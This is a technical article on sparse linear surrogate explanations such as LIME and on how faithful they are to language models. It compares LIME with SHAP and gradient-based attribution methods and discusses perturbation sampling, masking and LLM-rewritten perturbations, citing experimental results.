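# Sparse linear surrogate explanations such as LIME, and how faithful they are to language models

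## What a linear surrogate explanation is and what it is supposed to tell us

A sparse linear surrogate explanation explains one prediction of a machine-learning model with a short list of parts of the input, usually words, each with a positive or negative weight. To produce it, a program repeatedly removes parts of the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. That weighted sum is the surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single input. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME is older than the language models people now apply it to, and researchers disagree about how far to trust its explanations of them.

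Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, which presents a software library for comparing explanation methods, worked through the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" Most readers would take this as a joke at the film's expense. The model, a multilingual language model called XLM-RoBERTa trained to judge sentiment, gave a probability of 0.92 to "Positive", 0.06 to "Neutral" and 0.01 to "Negative". (The paper's prose has the model answering "Negative", but the printed output is clear.) LIME's explanation of the "Positive" score was this:

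Great −0.07, movie −0.08, for +0.03, a −0.01, great −0.24, nap +0.17, ! +0.06

In a linear model, the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's influence and its magnitude gives the degree (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). The list therefore implies that the model classified the sentence as positive largely because of "nap" and in spite of "great". It also implies that the words act separately, so that removing both would change the score by the sum of their weights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption. They describe word scores of every kind as claims about which parts of the input matter more, and such claims can be tested.

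This explanation did badly. When Attanasio and colleagues deleted the words that LIME had marked as supporting "Positive", the probability fell by 0.01 on average. Deleting the words marked by SHAP, a related method that estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of the other words, lowered it by 0.41. SHAP had assigned 0.35 to each "great". The model was probably reacting to "great" whatever the context, and anyone who debugged it from LIME's list would have looked for a problem with "nap". This test covered only one sentence, so it doesn't show how faithful LIME is in general.

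### Models, outputs and access

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that the model learned in training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which recompute each token's list at every layer using information from other tokens.

Much of the research on explanations concerns models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is first pre-trained on a large body of unlabelled text. To turn it into a classifier, engineers add an output layer that produces one score per class and continue the training on labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning. A generative model, like those behind chatbots, instead gives a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It has no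 single class score, so researchers must first choose which score to explain.

A weighted sum describes log odds better than it describes probabilities. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a probability and its complement. Suppose two words contribute equally towards "Positive", starting from a probability of 0.5. The first might raise the probability to 0.88, and the second can then raise it only to 0.98, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In log odds, the same two steps run from 0 to 2 to 4, so each word adds the same amount.

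The choice of explanation method also depends on the investigator's access to the model. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which also use the model's internal structure. LIME only requires sending the model texts and reading its scores. Computing gradients requires the weights, or someone who has them and will run the computation. If a company offers a model only through a query interface, comparing the two kinds of method may therefore have little practical use.

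### What LIME minimises

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model being explained, and f(x) is its output for one class, such as the probability of "Positive". G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, and g is one candidate from it. G could be a family of decision trees or rule lists, but in practice it is nearly always the set of linear models.

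The candidate g takes as input a vector of zeros and ones, z′, that records which words are present. The full seven-token sentence above would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the same sentence without "nap" would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). A linear g is g(z′) = w · z′, the sum of the weights of the words still present. LIME deliberately explains predictions in terms of words rather than the embeddings the model computes with, because nobody can interpret a weight on the 212th coordinate of an embedding.

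The term π_x(z) measures how close a perturbed text z is to the original x, and so defines what "local" means. L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood. For linear models Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

A mistake on a text that lacks one word therefore adds more to the loss than a mistake on a text that lacks most of its words. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so the explanation can list at most K words. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is intractable, so LIME samples perturbations and approximates the minimum.

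The formula limits an explanation to K features so that a reader can understand it. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody will understand it by inspecting the weights, however accurate they are. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten words in their simulations and six when they asked people to choose between classifiers. The explanation is local because a short weighted sum is unlikely to describe a model as complex as a neural network everywhere, but it may describe the network's behaviour near one input. The features that matter there may differ from those that matter overall. Because the method does not depend on the model's type, it can explain classifiers that have not been invented yet, and a user can compare two quite different models on the same terms.

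These explanations were meant to help people decide whether to trust a model, and the 2016 paper gives an example in which a word list revealed a real defect. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's list for one of its predictions featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

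Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's direct evidence that LIME finds the right words came from models simpler than transformers. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features LIME should find. It recovered more than 90% of them on two sets of product reviews. They also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Whether this is true of transformers has to be tested, and the 2016 text experiments didn't include any.

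### Scores from gradients

The rival family skips the perturbations and asks how the output would respond to an infinitesimal change in each embedding. Write e_i for the embedding of token i and F for the model's output as a function of all the embeddings. The plain gradient, often called saliency, is

∂F / ∂e_i

Lyu and colleagues explain its weakness with a linear model, y = Σ w_i x_i. The gradient with respect to x_i is w_i, which measures how responsive the output is to the feature. What the feature actually contributes to the output is w_i x_i, and this can be large even when w_i is small. Input×Gradient makes the corresponding correction, multiplying coordinate by coordinate:

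e_i ⊙ ∂F / ∂e_i

Both formulas fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 thereafter. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, although the whole of the output is due to x. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input e′ to the real one:

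(e_i − e′_i) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′)) / ∂e_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. For text, the baseline could be an embedding of all zeros. Computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the model.

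With a language model, each of these formulas yields a vector for every token, with one number per coordinate of the embedding, but a reader needs one number per token. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used the two common reductions, the mean of the coordinates and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). These can give very different results. The vector (3, −3, 0, 0) has an L2 norm of about 4.2, but its mean is 0 because the positive and negative entries cancel. The norm is never negative, so unlike the mean, it can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Taking the norm also destroys completeness.

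The choice between the L2 norm and the mean can substantially change the measured quality of Input×Gradient explanations. For BERT on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Atanasova and colleagues report an average of 0.796 across their quality measures with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths away the differences between tokens.

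The sentence about the nap shows how far the methods can diverge. These are the scores that Attanasio and colleagues printed for "Positive", with the average fall in probability after deletion of each method's supporting words:

| Method | Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! | Fall after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −0.00 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
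| LIME | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The absolute values in the SHAP row and the last row add up to about 1, which suggests that the library rescales the scores, so their sizes are probably not changes in probability. The value at the bottom right is zero because the test deletes only words with positive scores, and that row has none. Even so, the gradient methods cover nearly the whole range of results here, from almost as good as SHAP to no better than LIME.

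Disagreement of this kind is normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. LIME depends on which perturbed texts count as the neighbourhood, and Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline and on the path from it. Two methods may therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they measure slightly different things.

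### Faithfulness and what people mistake for it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, or how well it matches the words they would have marked as important themselves. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words mattered to them would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

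Real cases are harder because an implausible list can mean either that the model relies on strange evidence or that the explanation is wrong. "Posting" and "Host" looked absurd, but the model was relying on them. "Nap" looks just as absurd as evidence for a positive review, but in that case the deletion test suggests that the explanation was wrong. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the list alone. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one shown to a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

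Local fit is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on the perturbed texts. A surrogate can have good local fit without being faithful to the model, but Ribeiro and colleagues probably encouraged people to equate the two by describing local fit as being "locally faithful" and including a measure of it, L, in their formula. For example, a classifier of loan applications might decide by the applicant's race when the text is intact, but by income whenever words are missing. A surrogate fitted to texts with missing words could match the classifier almost perfectly on those texts and would put all the weight on income. This example is contrived, but Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which unfaithful explanations concealed a model's reliance on race or gender.

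Stability is how little an explanation changes when it is recomputed or the input is trivially altered. It doesn't show that a method is faithful, since a method that always put all the weight on the first word would be perfectly stable while ignoring the model. Instability is more informative because it can expose a bad method. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption in the literature that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Under that assumption, explanations that differ widely in such cases cannot all be faithful.

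Each of these properties is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so it will always fail on some input. They think researchers should instead ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it an open validation problem. Sun notes that because a model's decision process is not observable, researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

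### The claim against surrogates

*Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), a paper about improving explanations of BERT and similar models, summarises a study by Atanasova and colleagues as finding that, for transformers, gradient-based methods generally "produce more faithful explanations compared to sparse meta-models". Here, "sparse meta-models" means surrogates such as LIME, the only method of this kind in that study.

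The claim covers only faithfulness as measured by a deletion test, which removes the top-scored tokens and observes how the predictions change. The transformer tested was BERT, fine-tuned as a classifier. Gradient-based scores are not at the top of the ranking, since the same passage reports a finding by Jain and colleagues that scores taken from the model's attention weights generally outperform them.

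"Gradient-based" is the loosest term, because Input×Gradient gives very different results when the mean replaces the L2 norm. Three years later, Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and declined to name a most faithful family, because the methods within each family vary too much to generalize.

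## Choosing the output, the units of text and the way to remove them

LIME is a family of methods because, before fitting the surrogate, the user must choose which of the model's outputs to explain, which units of text each get a weight, and how to remove a unit. The software has a default for each choice, and some of the defaults suit transformers badly.

### Which number to explain

Users of the LIME software library supply a function that takes a list of texts and returns a probability for every class. The library then fits the surrogate to the probabilities of one class. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that LIME therefore runs a regression even when the model is a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow a yes-or-no output, which may be all that a deployed system returns. With that output, the surrogate can learn something only if some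 perturbations change the decision.

By default, the library explains the class with index 1, counting from 0. For a yes-or-no classifier, that is usually the "yes" class. For a sentiment model with the classes negative, neutral and positive, in that order, it is "neutral", so a user who overlooks the default gets an explanation of the "neutral" score even when the model predicted another class.

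Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that, with many perturbations and no limit on the number of words, LIME's explanations are linear in the model, meaning that the explanation of the sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. Because the class probabilities always sum to 1, and a constant has zero weight on every word, a word's weights for the different classes sum to zero. With two classes, the weights for one are those for the other with the signs reversed, so only one set needs to be computed, but with three or more, each set can add information.

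A weighted sum describes probabilities worst when they are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a review contains three words that each add 2 to the log odds of "Positive", and that without them the model is undecided. Here is what happens as someone removes the three words in turn:

| Words removed | Log odds | Probability | Fall in probability at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
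| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

The words are equally important and act independently, but the effect of removing one ranges from 0.016 to 0.381. A linear surrogate gives each word a single weight, which is some average of these effects, and the average depends on how many other words are missing from the perturbed texts.

Log odds have the opposite defect, since they magnify unimportant differences. A move from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, as much as a move from 0.5 to 0.91, and the squared error in LIME's formula treats the two alike. If the model's output rounds to exactly 1, the log odds are infinite and the user has to cap them, and the choice of cap affects the fit. Between probabilities of about 0.2 and 0.8, the two scales are nearly proportional, so the choice between them hardly matters. Log odds seem better when the model is almost certain about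 the original text, as fine-tuned classifiers often are.

Researchers use both log odds and probabilities. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) scored single words by the change in log odds to base 2, so a score of 1 means the word doubles the odds. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) fitted LIME to probabilities. The sizes of weights from the two scales are not comparable.

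### Tokens, words or sentences

The surrogate has one coefficient for each unit, plus an intercept. By default, the LIME library uses distinct words as units. It splits the text at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, so punctuation gets no coefficient and "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". It removes all occurrences of a word together, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, as in one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, all ten share one coefficient.

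In lower case, "great movie for a great nap!" has seven tokens but only five distinct words. The default merges the two copies of "great" into one weight, although the first is praise and the second is part of the joke. Merging can also hide a word's effect. In "It was not cheap, but it was not bad", the first "not" makes the review worse and the second makes it better. Removing both might barely change the score, so "not" would appear irrelevant in the list even though each copy affects the review.

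Ignoring word order does limited harm to a bag-of-words surrogate, because the words left in each perturbation keep their original order when the model processes them. The surrogate would represent "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" identically, but it never has to distinguish them, because every perturbed text comes from the same sentence. However, the weights don't show why a word mattered. They may show that "not" made the prediction less favourable to the film without showing that it did so because it came before "good".

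Mardaoui and Garreau also show that LIME measures how close a perturbed text is to the original, and so its weight in the fit, only by the number of distinct words missing from it. A text that has lost all ten copies of "the" therefore gets the same weight as one that has lost a single rare adjective.

The alternative is to give every position in the text its own coefficient. The library's documentation advises this only for classifiers that use word order in some way, and every transformer does. ELI5, another library with its own version of LIME, by default uses a surrogate that counts words and short sequences of words. Its documentation warns that this surrogate may not be powerful enough to imitate a classifier that reacts to a word at the beginning of a document. The ferret library, which was made for transformers, runs LIME on token positions. It also sets the number of features to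 the number of tokens, so its LIME explanations are not sparse unless the user shortens them afterwards.

Tokens are the units the model reads, but they are not always whole words. A tokenizer might split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and deleting "un" then reverses the meaning. The weight on "un" would reflect a real effect, but a reader who expects a list of words may not know how to interpret it. Summing the weights of the pieces afterwards only partly solves this, because the perturbed texts will still have included parts of words. Grouping the pieces into words before perturbing the text avoids the problem.

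For long texts, the main concern is the number of units, because d units can be present or absent in 2^d combinations. The seven tokens about the nap have 128 combinations, fewer than the 5,000 perturbations that LIME generates by default, so the program could try them all. The passages in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, average 299 tokens, which gives about 10^90 combinations. If such a passage has 15 sentences and each sentence is one unit, there are 32,768 combinations. The surrogate then has 15 coefficients to estimate instead of about 300, and a person can read all of them. However, a sentence's weight doesn't reveal which word in it mattered, or whether two words in it cancelled out. That loss of detail may be acceptable for long prompts and generated answers.

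Some behaviour cannot be explained with any of these units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch of the image is responsible, so a list of patches cannot express the rule. Similarly, if a text classifier favoured long reviews, every word would get a small positive weight for adding to the length, and a reader would probably mistake the list for noise.

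### What happens when half the words are missing

A program could remove "great" and "nap" from the end of the sentence by deleting them, which leaves "Great movie for a!", by putting a placeholder in each gap, or by filling the gaps with fluent text, as in "Great movie for a rainy day!" The last version reads best, but the joke is gone and "rainy day" has its own associations, so the change in the model's output no longer measures only the effect of removing the two words.

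By default, LIME deletes the words it removes. If the user chooses to treat each word position as a unit, instead of each distinct word, LIME replaces removed words with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ". A transformer's tokenizer would probably split that into several meaningless pieces, so it is better to supply the mask token from the model's pre-training, if it has one. BERT has one because its pre-training consisted largely of predicting masked words, but most generative models have none.

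LIME deletes half the words in a text on average, which does a lot of damage. ELI5's tutorial *black box text classifiers* prints a sample that its LIME-like sampler made from a post about kidney stones. The sample begins "As my kidney , isn' any can ." No one writes like this, so the sample is unlike the ordinary posts a classifier is trained on. Researchers call an input that is unlike the training data out of distribution.

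The surrogate learns almost entirely from damaged texts, since only one of the thousands of examples it fits is the original sentence. The kernel reduces the weight of the most damaged texts but does not exclude them. As with the contrived loan classifier, the surrogate may therefore describe only how the model treats damaged text. For instance, if a model outputs "Negative" whenever a sentence has no verb, the surrogate will put positive weight on the verb, even though the original sentence has one.

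Pham and colleagues measured the damage for BERT classifiers on three tasks: film reviews (SST), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and MultiRC. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Perturbation | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| LIME's deletions | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

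Broken grammar does not explain all of this. A review that has lost half its words has also lost half its evidence, so even a sensible model would make more mistakes on it. Hooker and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that when accuracy falls after a deletion, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input is the cause.

Hase and colleagues think this is the wrong reason to reject such perturbations. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words unambiguously caused the prediction to change. Asking what would have happened if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

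They reason that someone who reads that a word was "important" assumes the model learned from data to treat the word as evidence. But the model wasn't trained on damaged text, so its output there depends heavily on things like the random starting values of its weights, the order of the training examples and the settings its designers chose. These factors then affect the explanation. Hase and colleagues call the result "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanation doesn't mean what its readers think it means.

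They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, an investigator replaces the word with the mask token and measures the difference in the model's output. But the mask token never occurred in the sentiment training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, both give "superb" a 0.97 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask token alone 0.6 and the other 0.2. The importance of "superb" is then 0.37 in the first model and 0.77 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

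The argument is convincing for that case. How much it matters for ordinary sentences depends on how far out of distribution the perturbations are, and Pham and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues about this. Because deleting one token barely reduced accuracy, Pham and colleagues question whether methods that delete one word at a time need realistic replacements at all. They do not extend this to LIME, whose perturbations they describe as extremely out of distribution.

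A developer can also deliberately build a model that looks innocuous under such perturbations.

### Masking, and retraining the model to expect it

Some ways of removing a word do less damage than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers per task, on film reviews and on sentence pairs. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways: deleting them, replacing them with the mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, replacing them with samples from a language model, and changing the attention mask. They used the remaining accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the resulting texts were to the model. The attention mask is a list of zeros and ones that controls which tokens the others can draw information from. Setting a token's entry to 0 hides it from the other tokens without changing any positions.

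The attention mask and the mask token did best, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews, and the zero embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the same reviews. Filling the gap with a language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it is the only one of the five designed to produce natural text. Accuracy may be a poor measure here. If the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", a classifier that switches to "negative" is right about the new text but is counted as wrong.

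These results favour masking over LIME's default when the user can choose. Editing the attention mask requires access to the model's inputs below the level of text, which users have when they run a generative model on their own hardware. With a text-only interface, they can only delete or rewrite parts of the text.

Masking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hase and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, Counterfactual Training. During fine-tuning, they add to each batch a damaged copy of every text, which keeps the original label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. The model thus learns to handle fragments, which are no longer out of distribution. Accuracy on undamaged texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

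Retraining changed the explanations as well. Hase and colleagues, whose tests favoured LIME over gradients, also ran a simple random search for the words whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence. On every dataset, removing the words it found reduced confidence less in the retrained models than in ordinary ones, with a difference of up to 24 points. Some of the apparent importance of words in ordinary models was therefore probably a reaction to strange input. The retrained models may also depend less on any single word because they were trained on inputs with most words removed.

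The remedy's main limitation is that it produces a new model and explains that one. A developer who has not yet deployed a classifier can train it this way, and a small loss of accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for explanations that mean what people think they mean. But the remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing model has already made. Hase and colleagues also concede that they cannot guarantee it removes all influence of the random seed.

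### Letting BERT fill the gaps

If the model can't be retrained, the perturbed texts can still be made to look like normal text. Pham and colleagues did this by modifying LIME. They still chose the words to remove at random, but filled each gap with BERT's most likely prediction. Averaging over many predictions would have been too slow, and the top one usually had more than 80% of the probability. Each explanation used 1,000 perturbed texts.

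The modified LIME did slightly but consistently better on ROAR (remove and retrain). In this test, researchers remove the 10, 20 or 30% of words with the highest scores throughout the dataset, train new classifiers on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means that the explanation gave high scores to more useful words. Pham and colleagues ran three versions, one that deletes the words and two that replace them, and the modified LIME did better in all three. However, ROAR tests new classifiers, not the one that LIME explained. It shows that the words were informative about the label, which makes it likely, but not certain, that the original classifier used them.

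Using BERT did not improve agreement with the words that people had marked. On film reviews, the overlap between the words LIME chose and the marked words was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with BERT, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.568 to 0.557. Training BERT further on film reviews, so that its guesses would suit the genre, did not help. These scores measure plausibility, so they don't show whether the explanations became more faithful.

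The same paper contains a strong argument against fluent replacement, aimed at a different method. Input Marginalization, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes one word at a time, lets BERT suggest replacements, and averages the classifier's outputs over them in proportion to their likelihood. Let p be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, f(x) the classifier's output on the original text, and f̄ its average output over the other replacements. The change in output is

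f(x) − [p · f(x) + (1 − p) · f̄] = (1 − p) · (f(x) − f̄)

If BERT can easily predict the word, 1 − p is tiny and so is the change. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the change can be at most 0.0003, however much the classifier depends on "hot". Input Marginalization compares log odds instead of probabilities, but its scores also go to zero as p approaches 1.

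Pham and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time, so they could not have reflected anything about the classifier. Such cases are not rare, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49% of the time on film reviews, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC.

LIME with BERT should suffer from a milder form of this. Suppose BERT restores the original word in a fraction q of the texts where LIME has recorded it as absent. The measured difference between "present" and "absent" is then only about 1 − q times the true one, so predictable words get weights that are too small. With half the sentence missing, BERT has less context to predict from, so q should be lower. This may partly explain why fluent replacement helped LIME on ROAR but did not help the single-word method.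 Pham and colleagues' own explanation is that LIME's deletions do more damage, which leaves more room for improvement.

They also found that an explanation method can score better on a test that removes words the same way it does. When they judged explanations of film reviews by deleting the top words, deleting single words scored 0.424 and Input Marginalization 0.473, where lower is better. When they had BERT replace the top words instead, the order reversed, with 0.507 for deletion and 0.492 for Input Marginalization. Kim and colleagues, who proposed Input Marginalization, had used only the replacement test when they concluded that their method was better. An explanation method should therefore also be tested with a way of removing words that it doesn't use itself.

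### Letting a large language model rewrite the text

More recent methods have a large language model write the perturbed texts. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems with LIME's perturbations besides their broken grammar. They only delete words from the original sentence, so they can show the effect of removing a word but not of replacing it. They may also all fall in one class. If a review is so positive that no deletion makes the model call it negative, the surrogate is fitted without any examples from the other side of the boundary it is supposed to describe. LLiMe has a language model write neighbouring sentences with a wider vocabulary and ensures that they cover every class. It also returns the edits that would most affect the prediction.

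Free paraphrase changes many things at once. LIME-LLM, a method that appeared in January 2026, tries to prevent this with a "Single Mask–Single Sample" protocol. Each perturbation starts with one mask, which is a hypothesis about which words matter, and the language model fills it in to produce exactly one new text. Some fillings are neutral, such as an inoffensive word in place of a slur, and show what happens without the evidence. Others are meant to bring the text to the edge of another class. The language model writes all twenty perturbations for an explanation in response to one prompt. The surrogate gives more weight to texts that are close to the original in both wording and meaning.

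The developers tested it on BERT-style classifiers with 50 sentences from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews), HateXplain (toxic posts) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). They compared each method's ranking of the words with a set of reference words. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reference word ranks above a randomly chosen other word, so guessing gives 0.5. PR-AUC puts more emphasis on getting the top of the list right. Each cell gives ROC-AUC first and PR-AUC second:

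| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |

The developers report gains in ROC-AUC over LIME of 34 to 135%. The largest is on CoLA, where the score rises from 0.255 to 0.598. They attribute LIME's low score to broken sentences carrying no signal about grammar, but a method without any signal should score about 0.5. LIME scored so far below chance that reversing its ranking would have given 0.745, better than any method in the table, so the low score must have a systematic cause. One possibility is that LIME was explaining the class "acceptable", which would have put the words that make a sentence unacceptable at the bottom of the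 ranking. Whatever the cause, a percentage gain over such a baseline means little. The 34% gain on SST-2, where LIME was at chance, is easier to interpret.

LIME-LLM has a small advantage over Integrated Gradients, although it needs only the classifier's outputs and Integrated Gradients needs its weights. LIME-LLM leads in ROC-AUC on all three datasets, by 0.016 on SST-2 and by about 0.05 on the other two, but Integrated Gradients has the higher PR-AUC on SST-2 and, very slightly, on HateXplain. The developers think that gradients tend to single out one word, as human annotators do, whereas fluent rewriting has to change whole phrases and so spreads the importance over them. The scores above come from LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, its ROC-AUC was 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both.

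LLiMe did worse than ordinary LIME on SST-2, which supports the complaint about uncontrolled paraphrase. On HateXplain it failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrasing. LLiMe also needed 3,550 language model calls and 11 hours for the 150 explanations, while LIME-LLM with Claude needed 150 calls and just under an hour.

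The developers describe the reference words as human annotations, which is accurate only for HateXplain. For the other two datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words, guided by 30 hand-labelled examples for each, and two people checked a subset. The reference words are those that a person or a language model thinks should matter, and none come from the classifier, so the gains are in plausibility. The developers write that their main aim was to assess agreement with human reasons.

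## Sampling, weighting and fitting the surrogate

Once the user has chosen an output, the units and a way to remove them, the rest of LIME is a regression on random data. For a text with d distinct words, the library does the following by default:

1. Draw a whole number s from 1 to d, all equally likely.
2. Pick s of the d words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and record its output.
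4. Give this result the weight ψ(s/d), which falls as more words go missing.
5. Repeat until there are n = 5,000 texts, including the original, which enters once with a weight of 1.
6. Choose K words (10 by default) and fit a weighted sum of them to the outputs.

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed this procedure as the library ran it in October 2020, except that they kept a weight for every word instead of choosing K words. The defaults seem to have stayed the same. The copy of the source code on uithub contains the same values, and the project's index entry, ecosyste.ms' *lime*, in 2025 listed the last update as July 2024.

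### Drawing the perturbed texts

Because the program draws s first, every number of deletions, from one word to all of them, is equally likely. In a text of 30 words, 10% of the perturbed texts therefore lose three words or fewer and stay close to the original. One in 30 loses every word, and the model then has to classify a string of spaces and punctuation. For images, the library instead tosses a coin for each patch. If it did the same for each word in the 30-word text, about 96% of the perturbed texts would lose between 10 and 20 words and only about four in a million would lose three or fewer, so almost nothing in the sample would resemble the original.

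This way of sampling also makes words tend to survive together. If a given word is still present, s was probably small, so the other words are probably present too. In a long text, a given word survives in about half of the perturbed texts, but two given words both survive in about a third of them, rather than the quarter expected if words were removed independently. In general, p given words all survive with probability about 1/(p + 1).

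Running the model takes up most of the time needed to produce an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds with 5,000 samples, but an explanation of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Most queries for very short texts are repeats, because the library doesn't check for duplicates. It sends the model all 5,000 texts even for a two-word text, which has only four variants. Users who pay per query can store earlier answers in the function they supply.

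### How fast the weight falls

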